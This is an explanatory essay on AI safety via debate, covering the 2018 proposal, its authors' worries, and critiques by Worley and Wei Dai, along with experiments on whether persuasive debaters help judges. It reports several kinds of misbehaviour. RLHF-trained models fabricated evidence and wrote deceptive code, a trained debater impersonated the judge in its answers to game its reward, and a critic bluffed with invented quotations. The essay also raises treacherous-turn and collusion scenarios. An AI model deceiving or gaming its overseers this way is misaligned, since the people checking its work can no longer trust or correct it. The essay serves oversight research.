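# Early criticisms of AI safety via debate, 2018–2020, and how they have fared

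## The 2018 debate proposal and the worries its authors listed

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems in which two of them argue over a question in front of a human judge, who rewards whichever argued better. The hope is that the judge will get reliable answers to questions they couldn't work out or check alone, because each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. It belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists it among the field's primary approaches.

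The debate proposal addresses a difficulty in teaching AI systems what people want. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do, for example by labelling a photograph or steering a robot gripper onto a block. Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but people can still judge the results. Hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and say which looks more like one, and the system can learn from those judgments. For other tasks, people can't judge the results either. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, mentions an agent working in computer security and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

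A grader who can't tell good work from bad will reward whatever looks good. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on testing debate with people, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. A second AI system could point out flaws in the first one's answer, but its criticism may have flaws that the person can't see either, so that criticism needs to be criticised too. Continuing this process produces a debate.

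### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, whom the paper names Alice and Bob, and runs in five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

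The judge works from instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true ..." The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master Go and chess. If training has worked, the model opens with an answer it could defend, so the user can stop after step 2 and skip the debate. Since human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict their verdicts and letting it judge most of the practice debates.

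This differs from a courtroom or a school debating contest in two ways. First, nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither starts with the job of fooling the judge. Second, a debater can win by showing that a single one of the opponent's points is false or misleading, however good the rest are, whereas a competitive debater loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. The authors expected some judges to find the single-flaw rule unnatural. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one bad one may still believe the moving one.

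Some questions are too hard for any debate to settle, and on those the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. If debaters didn't have to defend it, a system could win by claiming ignorance on every question, which would make it useless.

The proposal depends on what the authors call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. If it holds, they hope for three more things. First, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own strategy alone. Second, ordinary training methods could find something close to such an equilibrium and stay near it. Third, debaters at equilibrium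 would be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures, which matters because a safe method that produces weak systems will tend to lose out to an unsafe one that doesn't. The authors are right to call these hopes, because even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, training could still end up far from an equilibrium or produce debaters too weak for anyone to want to use.

### Why one line of argument might be enough

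The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. This makes Alaska look right again, until Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels they have heard enough, and it shouldn't, because the judge felt that way about Bali before the passport came up.

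A thorough adviser would have covered much more, including the beaches in Bali, the Alaskan summer, the fact that it is currently February, and the case for Hawaii. All the possible points and replies form a tree. The true reason for the best answer is the whole tree, which is much too big to show anyone. But if both debaters already know the tree well, Bob will attack the case for Alaska at its weakest point and Alice will give the best possible defence, so the one path they follow is evidence about all the paths they skipped. If the case for Alaska holds up against the strongest attack Bob could find, it would presumably have held up against the weaker ones.

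Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good, since that depends on every way the game could continue. But the novice can count the score after two strong players have finished, and the winner's moves were probably the better ones.

This only works if debaters must keep their original answers. If Alice responds to the Bali suggestion with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. That would be a silly rule in a conversation between friends. "AI safety via debate" defends it because the concern is with debaters at the end of training, who would have thought of Hawaii beforehand.

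Shah (2018) wrote in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, a weekly digest of alignment research, that it was at first "quite unintuitive" how debate picks out one path from the tree. The vacation example may have contributed to the confusion. In *AI Safety via Debate*, a thread about the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes often about AI alignment, asked why Alice would raise the passport at all if she knew that expedited service was available. A strong player would not raise it. Irving replied that the example was overly simple and suggested considering debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments.

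### The theoretical case

The paper supports the tree picture with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, such as multiplying two numbers. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right evidence, even if finding that evidence would take a very long time. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check but can be hard to produce. PSPACE is, as far as anyone knows, much broader. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

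Now replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that looks at a question q and outputs yes or no. On its own H can answer questions in P. Give it one adviser, who supplies a piece of evidence x, and it can answer questions in NP: the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) come out yes. Add an opponent who may reply with any y, and the answer is yes if Alice has some x that holds up against every y Bob could pick. Each further turn adds another layer. With ∃ for "there is a move" and ∀ for "for every move", a full debate computes

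∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape can express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Complexity theorists had known this for decades, so the theorem's proof takes only a couple of lines. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

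Counting the primes from 1 to 16 shows how this helps. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. The rules require her to split that total between the two halves of the range, so she says four for 1 to 8 and three for 9 to 16. Bob knows that only the second figure is false, so he points to it. Alice splits again, saying two for 9 to 12 and one for 13 to 16. Bob points to 9 to 12, where the only prime is 11. She says one for 9 to 10 and one for 11 to 12. Bob points to 9 to 10, and Alice now has to call either 9 or 10 a prime. She picks 9. The judge notices that 9 is three times three, so Alice loses.

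The judge has done four small additions and checked one number. If Alice had said six at the start, all her later figures could have been true, and Bob would have had no error to point to. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute over the primes up to a billion takes about thirty rounds. The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the outcome and the halfway state, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step.

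To point at the false half, Bob has to know the true counts, which he can because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later traced a serious problem to that assumption. The theorem also idealises the judge, who has limited computing power but never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues say outright that these arguments are only analogies, and that they don't expect any practical learning system to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude only that, in principle, such a system could be limited by how capable the models are and how well people can train them, rather than by how much the judge can check.

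### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 no language model could hold a debate worth judging, so "AI safety via debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise a digit from a few of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. It got 48.2% of images right with four pixels and 59.4% with six. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to this judge, one at a time, up to a total of four or six. One player had to be honest and the other had to lie.

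They ran the game in two versions. In one, both players had to declare their digit before the first pixel, and the judge chose between those two digits. In the other, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
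| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made most of the difference. An uncommitted liar can reveal pixels that would suit several wrong digits and profit from whichever one the judge falls for, so the honest player has to guard against all of them at once. With four pixels, an uncommitted liar and the honest player moving first, honesty won just 51.0% of games. (Moving second is an advantage in this game whichever side one is on.)

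The headline gains, from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six, are not like-for-like comparisons, because the judge alone chose among ten digits, while in the committed game it chose between two, which is easier. On the other hand, "AI safety via debate" tested all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The uncommitted game gives a cleaner comparison, since the judge has ten options with or without debate. There, debate added 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six, which is still a real advantage for honesty.

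However, debate had this advantage in a setting that favored it. Both players could reveal only true pixels, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show, which is a small part of what a dishonest debater can do with words. The players were also untrained search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so the experiment gave no evidence about whether training finds good play. And they saw more of the picture than the judge but didn't reason better. The authors deliberately substituted this extra information for better reasoning because they had no debaters smarter than the people judging them. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), experiments on debate have often relied on a judge who lacks decisive evidence. When researchers in 2024 had weak judges evaluate stronger models in areas such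 as mathematics, coding and logic, debate showed smaller gains over consultancy (a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, with no opponent).

The team also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each player may say anything but can reveal only one pixel. In the paper's example, Alice, who is honest, says one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it's an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and Bob has to lie again to answer her. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win, so staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a chance. The team published no formal results from these games.

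### Amplification, the neighbouring idea

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came upon debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier scheme of Christiano's. In amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result, which prepares it for slightly harder questions. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, introduced it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a close relative of amplification. In theory the two can handle a similar range of questions, since one can define PSPACE through either long adversarial games or deep recursion. In basic amplification, however, a person must think of the subquestion that would reveal an error, whereas in debate an opponent has a strong incentive to find it. Amplification also explicitly relies on factored cognition,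 the hypothesis that hard questions break down into small pieces that a person can judge individually, and the prime-counting debate relies on much the same assumption.

### The authors' own list of worries

The paper spends a whole section on reasons the plan could fail. There are ten.

- Judges may believe what they want to hear, so that no argument shifts a false belief they already hold.
- Judges may not understand the debate, for instance when it concerns a proof thousands of pages long in a field they have never studied.
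- Honesty may not be the winning policy even before an unbiased judge, because some good reasoning weighs many strands of evidence or uses concepts the judge lacks.
- Learning to debate may use up capacity and leave the systems weaker than rivals trained in other ways.
- The argument for honesty covers optimal play, and real systems will only come close to it.
- Training may go in circles: debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lying pays again.
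- The judge's opinion may swing with each new statement, right up to the last.
- A debater may manipulate the judge psychologically, or break into the software that runs the game.
- When a question involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick random events that each look plausible and together are wildly improbable.
- Training a superhuman AI system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

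The list is unusually frank, and much of the later criticism makes a worry already on it more precise. "AI safety via debate" treats some of these worries as more serious than others. A judge who keeps changing their mind is easy to spot, since one can ask for their opinion after every statement. When judges aren't good enough for some class of questions, the harm depends on how the debate fails. Little is lost if it ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but "successful lies could be disastrous". Finding out which of these happens takes experiments on people, and Amanda Askell gave a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference in London on what social scientists could contribute. The paper places some dangers outside the proposal's scope. Debate is a way to get a training signal for complicated goals, and it does nothing to stop a system from behaving differently on inputs unlike those it trained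 on.

### Who objected to what, 2018–2020

- 3 May 2018: OpenAI announces the proposal, and the paper carries its authors' ten worries.
- May 2018: Wei Dai, in the LessWrong thread *AI Safety via Debate*, objects that short statements favour answers with short justifications, and doubts that one debater can always catch the other manipulating the judge.
- 9 May 2018: A LessWrong contributor writing as Vaniver plays the cat-and-dog game and comes away more optimistic, but worries, in Shah's summary, that debate succeeds on toy examples because they are toys.
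- 10 May 2018: Gordon Seidoh Worley, in *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, objects that debaters must commit to an answer before hearing the arguments and can't move to a better one.
- November 2019: Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey publish a mathematical model of when debate favours the truth and when it doesn't.
- February 2020: Barnes and colleagues report that dishonest debaters, in debates between people about physics, dodge questions and exploit ambiguous wording.
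- December 2020: Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.
- 29 December 2020: Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, asks whether debate can do without the assumption that hard questions break into pieces a person can judge.

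## Does training debaters to persuade a judge reward the truth?

Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, so it favours true statements only as far as they help to win. Gordon Seidoh Worley, one of the proposal's first critics, thought this a serious weakness. In his May 2018 commentary, he pointed out that people in ordinary debates often have reasons to lie, and he saw little reason to expect AI debaters to be different. Irving and colleagues hoped that judges would punish any lie an opponent exposed, but Worley found no compelling argument that judges could do this reliably. He did agree that competition would be a powerful way to improve the debaters. If he is right about the judges, that improvement makes the problem worse, because the debaters will get better at persuading judges of false claims.

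Worley raised the problem again, more precisely, in the comments under the February 2020 report by Barnes and colleagues. If developers train debaters on questions whose answers people can check independently, a system that tries to convince people of true things behaves just like one that tries to convince people of anything it can, because a judge who can check the answer will reject a false one. Training therefore can't favour one over the other. They behave differently only later, on questions people can't check, when the second system argues for anything it can get people to believe. Worley said this would amount to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. Another commenter was also quite worried, but saw this as an empirical question about human psychology and training methods, which would stay open until people had judged many debates.

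Training debaters to persuade a judge can go wrong in two ways. The judge may make mistakes during training and reward convincing but false arguments. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the system may behave differently on questions unlike those it was trained on. Irving and colleagues never offered debate as a solution to the second problem, and most of the later experiments are about the first.

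### Debaters who can't change their answer

Worley also objected to the rules. Debaters can't change their answers, so Alice can't switch to Hawaii and Bob wins with Bali. Worley considered this a loss for both, because one of them had found a better answer and couldn't use it. He blamed the zero-sum scoring, which rewards debaters for beating each other's answers but not for improving them.

Worley preferred "dialectic," in which a single system proposes a thesis and collects support for it and then for the opposite claim. Next it looks for a synthesis that fits all the evidence better than either claim did, and starts again from there. Worley disclosed that he had doubted debate before the paper appeared and was working on dialectic as a rival proposal. He also admitted that he had no general solution if the process failed to settle on better and better syntheses.

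Irving and colleagues' answer, that a fully trained Alice would have thought of Hawaii before the debate began, is a good one for debaters that strong, but Worley has a point about weaker ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative format somewhat like the one he wanted, in which two advisers work through their disagreements step by step and the judge checks the consensus they reach. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advising, it beat debate by 6.3% on average when the judge was weakest, and lost to debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. Scalable oversight is mostly about judges much weaker than the systems they oversee, so the result with the weakest judge gives Worley some support, though it comes from a single pair of advisers.

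### Why the proposal keeps the debaters opposed

Irving and colleagues described a danger of cooperation in the last of their ten worries. They conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. One remedy they considered was to reward both debaters whenever both were honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so in practice it would go to pairs of debaters who seemed honest. Two debaters could then collude by telling lies that fit together well enough to seem true. If one debater gains only when the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's lies.

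They added that the problem isn't unique to debate, because systems trained by trial and error already learn to exploit flaws in their reward functions. That's true, but it only shows that debate may be no worse than the alternatives. Debate is more complicated than asking a person to rate answers, so it needs to work better to be worth using.

Vaniver, the other LessWrong contributor to comment at length that month, was more hopeful than Worley. The reservation Shah reported, that debate may succeed on toy examples because they are toys, concerns the same gap between checkable and uncheckable questions. In the cat-and-dog game, one pixel that the judge can trust can expose a lie, but few disputes on topics such as economic policy can be settled that way.

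Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave a fuller reply in January 2021. He had once thought debate impractical because debates between people are so poor at reaching the truth, but he had come to think the comparison misleading. When two people debate, he argued, their one exchange reveals little about the others they might have had, because they can't foresee most of them. A debater who slips on one point may well be right overall, so human judges tend to forgive small errors, which add up.

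Debaters far more capable than people would know the tree of possible arguments well. Ngo compared this to a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. Each side would then catch the other's small mistakes, and any such mistake would probably be a deliberate lie. The judge can therefore be strict and rule that a debater who loses one point loses the whole debate. An honest debater will sometimes lose through bad luck under this rule, but developers can run AI debates many times, which should even out the luck.

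Ngo's reply makes the debaters better without making the judge any better, and a commenter under his post objected on exactly those grounds. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed under pressure from other people, so it may fail against a much more thorough search for something convincing. The commenter made the point with some simple statistics. Let U be how convincing an argument is, V how sound it is, and D = U − V the part of its appeal that has nothing to do with soundness. If V and D vary independently along bell curves centred on zero, an argument with appeal u has an average soundness of

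u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D))

If V and D vary equally, an argument with an appeal of 3 has an average soundness of 1.5. If the variance of D is ten times that of V, an argument with an appeal of 11 has an average soundness of only 1. The most convincing argument is still sounder than a typical one, but much less sound than it looks. The problem can be worse when V and D are not normally distributed. If the appeal of some arguments hardly depends on their soundness, a wide enough search will find them.

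Ngo largely agreed. He expected debate to fail eventually as the search got stronger, and hoped that by then it would have helped researchers find a better method, though he had no strong intuition about whether it would. However, the calculation does not account for the opponent, an equally skilled debater who looks for flaws in the argument. If unsound arguments are easier to attack, the opponent's criticism reduces the part of their appeal that has nothing to do with truth. Researchers can measure whether it does so fast enough to keep up with the stronger search.

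### As debaters improve, does the judge get more answers right?

One way to test this is to have debaters of different skill each debate a copy of themselves, so that both sides are equally skilled, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Skill here means how often a debater wins, whichever answer it has to defend. As skill rises, the judge's accuracy should fall if rewarding persuasion leads away from the truth, and rise if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

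Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran this test with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They took hard reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. For each question, the experimenters assigned one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously over three rounds, in up to 150 words each time. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked exact quotations as verified.

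The team varied the debaters' skill by using four language models and making some versions more persuasive without retraining them. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and another model, which can't see the story, picks the one it rates as most likely to persuade the judge. They also had models revise their arguments in response to criticism, which worked less well. They then ran a tournament between 20 of these debaters and rated each on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. None of this used the correct answers, which matters because people overseeing systems more capable than themselves often won't have them.

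Debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When they debated copies of themselves on new questions, judges picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancy, which uses a single adviser, judge accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. The table gives judge accuracy with the most persuasive debaters and advisers, which were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that chose the best of 16 arguments.

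| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. The human figures come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgements in the final phase. Most of their mistakes in debates happened because the honest debater argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations, which suggests better debaters would have helped.

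Part of the fall in accuracy under consultancy follows from the design. Khan and colleagues gave each adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so an adviser who always convinced the judge would leave the judge right exactly half the time. In debate, one side must lose, so extra skill on both sides could push accuracy up or down. The rise in accuracy is therefore evidence against Worley's objection. However, the rising trend comes from model judges, and the human judges in the table saw only one strong kind of debater.

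The set-up also helped the honest side in several ways. Accuracy fell when the team removed the quotations and left only the arguments, and rose above its usual level when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations. So the debaters' own words on balance helped the dishonest side, and much of the honest side's advantage came from evidence the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. A model more willing to lie might have reduced the honest side's advantage.

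Finally, choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on the judge than training the debaters does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training did raise the judge's accuracy, by four percentage points.

### Persuasion without an opponent

The evidence from ordinary training on human feedback is less reassuring. Developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two small models, one answering QuALITY questions and the other writing programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run and test.

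People approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. On QuALITY, with a reward model built from judgements collected by Khan and colleagues, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing between the two answers. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

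Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the question-answering model picked out misleading evidence or made it up, and the programming model wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tend to try. Worley was therefore right to fear that a system rewarded for convincing people who can't check everything may learn to convince them of falsehoods.

But these models had no opponent, so Wen and colleagues were studying something close to consultancy, where Khan and colleagues had also seen persuasion lower accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result. When model judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, a confidently wrong adviser sharply reduced their accuracy, while debate kept it steadier. However, a correct adviser alone helped the judges more than debate did.

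Comparing Khan and Wen does not show how much the opponent contributed, because the two experiments also differed in time limits, training and the use of verified quotations. A better comparison would be to train the same model with and without an opponent, using the same judge.

### The same model with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind. A model, Alice, solves a hard mathematics problem. In the version without an opponent, a weaker language model reads her solution and votes several times on whether her final answer is correct. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique of her solution before the judge votes, and his reward is the share of votes against her. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. The judge never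 changes, and the researchers used the correct answers only to check how it was doing, not for training.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less. Alice had learned, among other tricks, to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. When training was 30% complete, she did this about 90% of the time. With Bob in the game, this behaviour didn't become dominant, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only a little higher with Bob, at 74.7% against 72.6% without him. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%.

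Keeping accuracy at its peak is useful because, without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. But the result depends on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without word limits, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and was soon winning almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Khan and colleagues had also capped the length of their debaters' arguments, after finding that a GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. However, word limits also make it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle mistake.

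Even with the limits, Bob wasn't always honest. When the team weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, Bob began to bluff and invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply helped the judge recover, although she also turned to capital letters and accusations. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to set Bob's reward, without showing them to him. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. This is some evidence against the hope that the truth will win once a capable debater knows it.

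### Critics who know better than the judge

The other experiments of 2026 suggest that a debater's knowledge advantage over the judge matters more than its skill at arguing. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) starts from the concern that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. The team used repeated sampling as a low-compute stand-in for training, much as Khan and colleagues had. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning added little.

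*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports something similar for programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. It helped only in the pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The benefit also depended on the judge checking the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges did much less checking of their own after hearing from a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

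*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people again, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants had no verified quotations, and the experimenters arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser made no significant difference. When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance.

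The improvement among people is good news for debate, but 57.6% is not far above guessing and well below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found with quotations from the story. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the gap comes from the missing quotations. Carro and colleagues also used debaters of a single skill level, so their experiment can't show whether more persuasive debaters would have helped or misled these readers.

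### Questions nobody can check

The objection that better persuaders will mean worse answers has not held up well in its simplest form. On questions with known answers, more skilful debaters have mostly helped judges, or at least not made them less accurate, as long as the judge had trustworthy evidence or the speeches were short. When there is only one persuader, however, the evidence supports Worley.

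His question about what happens after training is still open, partly because it's hard to test. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. Experimenters can hide those answers from the judge and the training process, as Kenton and colleagues did, but the questions are still ones that somebody can check. Kenton and colleagues also trained and tested their debaters on the same kind of mathematics problem, so their results don't show how the debaters would behave on a question about policy or ethics. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones on such questions.

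*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models were most persuasive when defending the position they already held. This fits the idea that lying is a handicap. But the models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when arguing against their own position. The persuasive advantage would also help a debater that sincerely holds a false belief convince the judge of it.

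Another result from Kenton and colleagues makes Worley's concern more pressing. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to persuade the judge transferred to new problems better than the ability to solve them did. They explain that a judge tends to make the same mistakes whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If that holds more widely, a debater that has learned to exploit a judge on questions people can check can probably also do so on questions people can't check.

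## Wei Dai on short statements and the cost of honest arguments

Even a judge who never falls for a bad argument has limited time, and some true answers take a long time to defend. Wei Dai raised several objections of this kind in May 2018, a few days after the paper appeared. He liked the proposal and thought it would be about as hard to get working as amplification. Irving, who had no LessWrong account, replied through Wei Dai, and Christiano joined the discussion.

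### Short statements mean many rounds

Irving and colleagues wanted statements to be short partly for safety, because they doubted that one short sentence could manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. Wei Dai questioned that, and also pointed out that short statements are inconsistent with the PSPACE theorem. In the theorem, each statement can grow with the length of the question, and for a task like writing a program, the answer's length matters too. If statements have a fixed length, their number has to grow instead.

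The prime-counting debate shows how quickly the number of statements can grow. Counting the primes up to a billion took about thirty rounds. Counting them up to a number with 1,000 digits would take about 3,300, and the figures Alice must state would average about 500 digits. If a statement can hold only 100 digits, she needs roughly 17,000 statements. Ten times as many digits in the original number would require a hundred times as many statements. Wei Dai expected the number of rounds to become impractical for writing a novel or a large program, or for helping a user based on everything known about them.

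The paper partly answers this by noting that debaters can show the judge small pieces of a long question or answer, which keeps the debate short whenever one piece contains the decisive flaw. Irving and colleagues also considered a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. This still works in theory, but they worried that people judging from so few statements at a time would make more mistakes. In his reply, Irving agreed with Wei Dai's point about the theorem.

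### Answers that are easy to defend

Developers could limit the length of statements and the number of rounds. Wei Dai thought this would favour answers with short justifications, and gave software as an example. One program may be better designed than another, with parts that fit together better and are easier to change later. Explaining this can take many pages, whereas a single measurement shows which program is smaller or faster. Debaters who couldn't argue about design would have to compete on size and speed, which probably isn't what the judge wanted.

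Irving agreed that the bias exists, but said one could also call it a bias towards "answers that we can be confident of". He wasn't sure which description was more accurate. He thought the important question was whether short debates would give misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know."

The paper describes how a debater could justify answering "I don't know." Suppose the question is who wins from some position in Go, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. They then play on, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, Alice was wrong. Otherwise, she has justified her claim of ignorance. Irving and colleagues admitted that developers could only partly check whether the systems were claiming ignorance appropriately. Developers would notice if the systems claimed it all the time,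 but they might miss a case where Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob could not win by pointing that out.

"I don't know" answers don't help much with the software example, because the judge can be quite sure which program is faster and still be wrong to treat speed as a measure of quality. Irving's description fits a question with one definite answer that takes too long to prove, whereas in the cases Wei Dai describes, quality has several parts and some are easier to argue about than others. A skilled debater could reduce the bias by turning a point about design into a short prediction, such as that adding a second currency to the rival program would mean changing forty files. But some good qualities don't show up in any single example, and the judge would still undervalue them.

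### Attacking the worst of many weak points

The single-flaw rule causes problems when an answer rests on many pieces of weak evidence, since any one of them may well be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence.

Wei Dai replied that a debater with limited time will often get these confidence levels wrong. If she is honest and well calibrated, she'll be overconfident about as often as underconfident. Bob can then pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one she overstated most.

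An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose Alice makes 20 claims that each deserve 70% confidence, and her estimates scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Her average estimate will usually be within two or three percentage points of the truth. Bob studies ten of the claims closely enough to learn the right figure for each. On average, the most overstated of those ten will be about 15 percentage points too high, so Bob can show the judge that Alice gave 85% confidence to a claim that deserved 70%.

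If the judge forgives errors of up to 10 points, Bob will still find a bigger one in about 82% of debates. A dishonest Alice can also exploit the allowance. Suppose she has 20 independent pieces of evidence, all worthless, so that each should leave the judge at 50%. She can claim 60% for each, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, without being penalised. The combined odds in favour of her answer are then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

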